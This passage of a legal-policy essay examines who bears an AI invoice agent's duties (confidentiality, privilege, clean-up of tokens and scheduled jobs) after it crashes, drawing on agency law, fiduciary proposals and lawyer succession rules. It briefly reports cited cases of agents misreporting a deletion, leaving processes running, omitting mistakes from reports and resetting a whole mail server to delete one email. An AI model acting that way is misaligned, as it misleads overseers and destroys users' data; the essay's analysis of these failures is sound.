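The ruling is narrower than it may sound. The judge suggested that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had directed the client to use Claude, because Claude might then have resembled a professional assisting the lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) describes these remarks as more interesting than the result. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling also does not settle cases involving non-public tools or a different privacy policy. It contrasts the case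 with a Michigan ruling about someone who used ChatGPT while representing themselves. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* identifies the Michigan case as *Warner v. Gilbarco* and says it protected AI-assisted work prepared for a lawsuit.

The invoice agent's records would probably not be privileged even if a person had written them, because matching invoices is ordinary business, not legal advice. But if the company starts to investigate and asks its lawyer which employees might have forged the approvals, that conversation is probably privileged. If it asks the agent instead, a court may later order the company to hand over the answer, including speculation about innocent people. The company should call its lawyer first and let the lawyer decide whether to use an agent, preferably under a contract that keeps the data confidential.

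### The salaries and the suspected forgery

The agent didn't need the salaries to match invoices, so it should carry nothing about them into later tasks. The useful lesson is that the invoice folder contains payroll data. The operator can then move the file or remove the next agent's access, either of which protects the salaries better than telling the agent to be discreet.

The company does need to remember the suspected forgery, but not everywhere:

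| Information | Where it may stay | Where it shouldn't go |
|---|---|---|
| Individual salaries | The company's original file, and the existing copy until the investigation no longer needs it | Persistent memory, shared lessons, training data |
| What the agent observed about the signatures | The handover record, the log and sealed storage | Memory that other customers' agents can read, training data |
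| The agent's guesses about who was responsible | Sealed storage, for the investigator | Persistent memory, the handover record, training data |
| The rule that nobody may pay invoice 340 yet | The handover record and, if needed, the company's own memory until someone settles the matter | Other customers' memory |
| The general lesson that approvals can be forged | Instructions for all the service's agents | No restriction, if it identifies nobody |

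A memory about invoice 340 should state the rule and point to the handover record without naming the manager, and it should have an expiry or review date. Otherwise, agents may still treat invoices from the same manager as suspicious years after an investigation has cleared them. The next agent doesn't need the name to follow the rule, because it only has to leave the invoice unpaid.

The hardest case is when the forger is a supplier that also sells to the service's other customers, who would want to know. Under the lawyers' rule, the service couldn't name the supplier without the company's consent or another exception. It could check signatures more carefully for everyone, since that reveals nothing about the company and does it no harm. It should also ask the company for permission to warn the others. The company may well agree, but it might prefer to wait until the police have finished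 or it has recovered its money.

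## Who answers for these duties once the agent is gone

The duty to keep staff salaries confidential may last for decades, but the instance that read them may have run for less than an hour. If it left an access token active, or reported that a job had stopped when it was still running, nobody can call that instance back to fix the problem, so somebody else has to answer for its duties.

US agency law can't hold the software itself to account. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (section 1.04, comment e), a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal, because programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The law therefore treats the invoice agent more like a tool of the company than an employee. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), describes the Restatement's position as the apparent consensus, though one could argue for applying more of agency law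 as programs become more autonomous. A textbook by Kleinberger (2011) says a program can't even be a go-between.

There are three main views about who should bear the duties instead:

- only people and companies owe anything
- developers should train the duties into the model as standards of conduct
- the law should make developers and operators fiduciaries, who must put the user's interests before their own

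A crash makes all of these duties hard to meet, because the agent can no longer explain or clean up. Suppose the invoice agent crashes at 16:15, ten minutes after submitting payment batch B-17 and moments after opening invoice 340. The nightly job is still on, the token still works, the key is still in the script, and nobody has been told about the signatures.

### What keeps a human agent honest

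Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law gives people reasons to act loyally rather than assuming they are naturally loyal. A human agent who betrays a principal can lose money, reputation and sometimes freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it.

This matters at the end of a task, when a bookkeeper about to tell the company that a file is gone has a selfish reason to check first. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Another agent started background processes with no condition for ending them. It correctly described the risks when asked about them in the abstract, but left the processes running. Both cases come from *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

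The main drawback of fear of punishment is that it gives a bookkeeper a reason to hide mistakes. But models also leave mistakes out of their reports, so the company loses the benefit of that fear and still gets incomplete reports.

If liability can't deter the agent, the law could place it on the companies behind the agent, but Cheong and colleagues think this would be difficult. One company may train the model, another host it, and a third build the agent software. Without good logs, an outsider can't tell whether a harmful result came from carelessness or from a deliberate trade-off. The rule that makes employers answer for their employees is also hard to apply to agents. It depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job, which courts often decide by looking for personal motives or failings such as drunkenness.

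### Only people and companies owe anything

On this view, a company can't escape liability by blaming its agent. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to honour. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recounts that the airline, in the dispute that followed, suggested the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That argument would have left the passenger with a claim against software that owns nothing. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

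According to *Operational Agency* (2026), AI is still property under current law, with no rights or duties and therefore no direct liability. The law treats companies as persons even though they aren't human, so in principle it could do the same for software. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company's responsibility ultimately traces back to identifiable humans. It cites the scholars Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing US statutes already let a limited liability company follow an algorithm's decisions, and Lynn LoPucki, who warns that such companies could escape effective regulation. Giving the invoice agent its own company would help nobody unless that company had money and still existed after the run ended.

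This view doesn't say which person or company is responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duty must fall on someone else, but calls who bears it legally an open question. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests giving responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would answer for missing logs and for ignoring a revoked permission, while the account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions. If the company's own manager forged the approvals, the bookkeeping service would still be responsible for the token it left active, but not for the forgery.

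Companies routinely owe duties that they can perform only through their staff and machines, so the service can owe a duty to deal with the copied key even though only the agent knew about it. A critic could object that nobody can perform a duty they have never heard of, but the service chose the agent, and it could have chosen software that scans scripts for keys.

After the crash, the service still exists and owes everything it owed at 16:14, which gives this view an advantage over the others. But if nobody notices the crash until Monday, the service's responsibility may only mean that it pays for the damage.

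### Training the duties into the model

Compensation comes after the harm, so it cannot stop a nightly job that the agent left running. While the agent is working, only the model can decide to record where it copied a key. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that agents comply with the law or violate it in practice, whatever their legal status, so there is a case for training them to comply.

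In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, "law-following AI". The law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and developers would have to build agents that refuse unlawful instructions. Desai and Riedl make a more modest proposal in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), which is to use agency law as a list of harms that software should avoid. They find that current alignment work leaves out loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to address both.

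Desai and Riedl rely on APIs as well as training. Agents usually act through other programs' APIs, which can refuse a request regardless of how the model was trained. For example, the company's scheduler could reject any job that an agent submits without an end date. The nightly job would then stop after a week, whether or not the agent crashed.

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate Claude's judgment because fixed rules can't cover every situation. Judgment works well for unusual leftovers, such as a key left in a script. It works less well for revoking access, which has to happen every time, and Anthropic accepts that clear rules make more sense where mistakes would be serious and predictability matters.

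Training an agent to tidy up doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line, so developers can't rule out unlawful conduct as they might in ordinary code. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 14 leading agents in which 18 months of gains in accuracy had not brought similar gains in reliability. Newer models may do better, but an agent that tidies up 19 times out of 20 still leaves a live token the 20th time. Tidying up can also do harm, as when an agent in *Agents of Chaos* reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

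Training can only affect what the agent does before 16:15, so developers should train it to keep the handover record up to date throughout the task, not just to write a good final message.

The company also cannot enforce a standard of conduct against the model. It can enforce a promise by the service to use a model that meets the standard, but then a company again holds the duty.

### Making the companies fiduciaries

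Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, propose a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers (their term for operators) of agents used by consumers. They leave the software out because it isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. The companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
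- avoid steering users towards their own products when this materially harms the users' interests
- use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

They doubt courts will impose this duty under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly. So they want Congress to create it, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. Their model is the US law on employee benefits, which makes a firm a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

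Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that many developers already owe such duties. A developer that designs an assistant to seem attentive and invite reliance has undertaken to act in the user's interest, and fiduciary law can enforce that undertaking even when the contract denies it. The duties include loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and Lange assigns them to whichever company controls the relevant part of the system.

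Cheong and colleagues recommend that companies tell users plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries. This would accurately describe what users get today, but on Lange's view it might not release the companies from any duty. They disagree about whether users may rely on how a product behaves or only on what its terms promise. A company that needs its invoices paid shouldn't depend on how a court would decide this.

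*Designing Loyalty* proposes four obligations, of which confidentiality is the strongest once an agent has stopped. Its rule on data covers every later use, and a company can breach it even if it causes no loss. The other three mostly concern what happens during the task.

The main gap is that a duty of loyalty doesn't cover a crash. If the service forgets about the live token for a year but favours nobody and earns nothing from it, it has been careless without putting its own interests first. Lange's duty of care fits much better, but Lange is mainly concerned with people who use an assistant over a long period and entrust it with personal matters. A company's accounts are a rather different case.

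Genasci Smith and colleagues also limit the duty they propose to the scope of what the user delegated. A service could argue that the delegation, and so the duty, ended with the crash. A statute imposing this duty should therefore state that it continues until somebody has closed the agent's access and told the user.

### What lawyers do about sudden death

A lawyer who works alone may die or become disabled with duties unfinished, just as an agent may crash. According to Comment 5 to Rule 1.3, on the Nebraska Judicial Branch website, the duty of diligence may require a sole practitioner to prepare a plan naming another competent lawyer to review the files, notify each client of the death or disability, and decide whether anything needs immediate protection.

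The State Bar of California's advisory *Formal Opinion No. 2024-209* (2024) describes a lawyer who had practised alone for almost 30 years and had no plan for an absence. When the lawyer spent more than a month in hospital, colleagues in the same building wanted to help, but nobody else could open the lawyer's calendar, email, files or bank accounts. The lawyer missed court appearances and deadlines, one client lost a settlement offer, and another couldn't get settlement money that the lawyer was holding. As Ezel's *CABAR 2024* summarises the opinion, the lawyer's breach was failing to recognise that the practice needed a plan, not falling ill.

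This reasoning applies well to agents. An agent can't be at fault for a power cut, but its operator can be at fault for not planning for one. California lawyers have to consider factors such as their age, health and firm size when deciding whether they need a plan. An operator clearly needs one, since every instance works alone and some will certainly crash.

An agent's succession plan has to exist before the task begins. For the invoices, it could work like this:

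1. **Notice the crash.** A monitoring program on a different computer expects a signal from the agent software every minute. If ten minutes pass without one, it treats the run as over.
2. **Tell someone.** The program alerts a named person and a deputy, neither of whom approves invoices. It attaches the latest handover record.
3. **Stop what is safe to stop.** It pauses the nightly job and revokes the agent's tokens. The plan lists which actions are safe to take automatically.
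4. **Leave the rest to a person.** The named person looks up batch B-17 and decides what to do about it, using their own access to the payment system.
5. **Choose a successor.** The person decides whether somebody should finish the invoices or only tidy up.

Steps 2 to 4 match the designated lawyer's three tasks. The comment has no equivalent of step 1, because people generally notice when a lawyer dies, while a crashed agent looks much like one that is taking a long time.

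Under the California opinion, a lawyer who agrees to step in must check for conflicts of interest before taking on any clients, and must tell those clients whether he or she will represent them or only handle administration. A successor agent needs similar limits, so one assigned only to tidy up shouldn't have permission to pay invoice 341.

The Law for Lawyers Today (2017) reports that Florida requires lawyers to designate an "inventory attorney", while Indiana lets them name an "attorney surrogate" at their annual registration. In California, if nobody has agreed to take over a lawyer's unfinished matters, a court can appoint another lawyer to wind down the practice, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Ethical Considerations in Practice Transitions*.

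Agents have no such official safeguard. If the bookkeeping service suddenly goes bankrupt, a court may appoint someone to deal with its debts, but that person may never learn about a customer's nightly job. The customer should therefore keep its own list of the agent's tokens and scheduled jobs, and be able to cancel them itself.

### Who does what, and when

This table assigns each task to whatever can most reliably carry it out.

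| Duty | Assigned to | Reason | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the succession plan | Operator | It chooses the agent, its access and its contacts | Before the task starts |
| Keep the log | Agent software | The model shouldn't be able to edit it | As each step happens |
| Keep the handover record | Model | Only the model can explain its choices as it makes them | From the first step |
| Give the reason for withdrawing | Model | No other part of the system knows what it noticed | Before its last turn ends |
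| Report that the work has stopped | Agent software | It can detect the end of a run when the model can't report it | Within minutes |
| Stop or flag late effects | Operator | It can still reach the scheduler after a crash | Before each effect is due |
| Revoke tokens | Agent software | It holds them and knows when the run ends | After the handover, or at once in an emergency |
| Replace copied keys | Operator | It can find the other programs that use them | As soon as someone finds a copy |
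| Return files and delete the operator's copies | Operator | It controls the storage | On the company's instruction, after any legal hold |
| Protect and delete stored conversations | Developer | Nobody else can reach its systems | Until it has deleted them |
| Keep confidences out of later tasks | Operator | It decides what goes into memory | As long as the information exists |
| Correct errors found later | Operator | It still exists and can contact the company | When it learns of them |

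The model's two tasks are the most likely to fail in a crash, so the agent software should save the handover record somewhere else after every update. If the computer running that software also fails, the monitoring program in the succession plan takes over the software's tasks.

The first and last columns matter more than the second for deciding who is accountable. The operator answers for the five tasks that the model and the agent software carry out, because it chose both and could have tested them. If a supplier provided a defective model or defective software, the operator can try to recover its losses from that supplier.

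Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude" when explaining why Claude should trust it more than operators. That isn't a promise to cover a company's losses. Operators accept responsibility for appropriate use when they agree to Anthropic's usage policies.

### What the company can do if nobody acts

A lawyer who abandons a client can face professional discipline, a malpractice claim and, for a serious breach, the loss of fees. The Contra Costa County Bar Association warns that a lawyer may face discipline and a malpractice claim just for having no succession plan. Discipline is especially useful because the client doesn't have to prove a loss.

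According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), no major jurisdiction had passed a law that directly addressed liability for autonomous agents by mid-2026. It advises businesses to assume that the deployer will be liable unless a contract assigns liability to someone else.

| What went wrong | Possible remedy in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reported the crash | A contract claim against the service | The contract may not require notice, or may cap the payment |
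| A thief used the live token | A contract or negligence claim | US courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss |
| The service advertised a clean-up feature that didn't exist | Action by a consumer protection agency, or a claim for misrepresentation | The agency chooses its cases, and the company has to prove its own |
| The salaries leaked, and EU data protection law applies | Compensation for staff, and fines | Staff have to show that they suffered damage |
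| There was no handover record | A contract claim, if the service promised one | No law made specifically for agents requires one |

US model legislation on electronic transactions recognises contracts made by software, so a payment date the agent agreed with Harlow Ltd may still bind the company after the agent is gone.

Product liability law offers some help, but mostly to individuals rather than companies. Cheong and colleagues point to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault and eases the burden of proof when the producer holds the evidence. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But the directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't cover a company that paid its suppliers twice. The European Commission has withdrawn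 a separate proposal on liability for AI. In the United States, it is still unsettled whether an agent counts as a product or a service.

*Agents of Chaos* mentions another theory, unjust enrichment, under which courts could make developers give up profits they earned unfairly at other people's expense. This would be the closest equivalent to a lawyer losing fees, but no established doctrine covers agent failures.

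US consumer law depends heavily on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, including claims about an "AI lawyer". They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough to enforce a duty of loyalty, because users rarely see a breach and usually lose little from it. Similarly, a forgotten access token does the user no harm until somebody steals it.

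New legislation has made little progress. Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. In June, Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act. Under the draft, agent providers would register with the FTC, and NIST would develop standards for credentials that expire and that users can revoke. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't require registered companies to adopt those standards. The bill was still a discussion draft as of August.

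Data protection law is the strongest of these remedies where it applies. Under the GDPR, staff whose salaries leaked can claim compensation for the damage from whichever company broke the rules. A regulator can also fine a processor up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring its duties. As with lawyers' discipline, the regulator doesn't need to show that anyone lost money. But the GDPR protects only personal data, so it provides no remedy for an unfinished spreadsheet.

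If the company runs the agent itself, it has no service to sue, and the developer's standard terms may offer little. The company can still owe duties to its staff and suppliers. If it uses a bookkeeping service, it can put most of the missing duties into the contract: notice of a crash within 15 minutes, revocation within an hour, a current handover record, and a refund for each failure. The refund should be a fixed amount because the actual loss may be hard to prove. *Delegation Rights* suggests that regulators could also require high-risk providers to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help if the service has no money left.

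The company should also ask for a test in which the service stops a harmless practice run without warning and measures how long the named person takes to find out.
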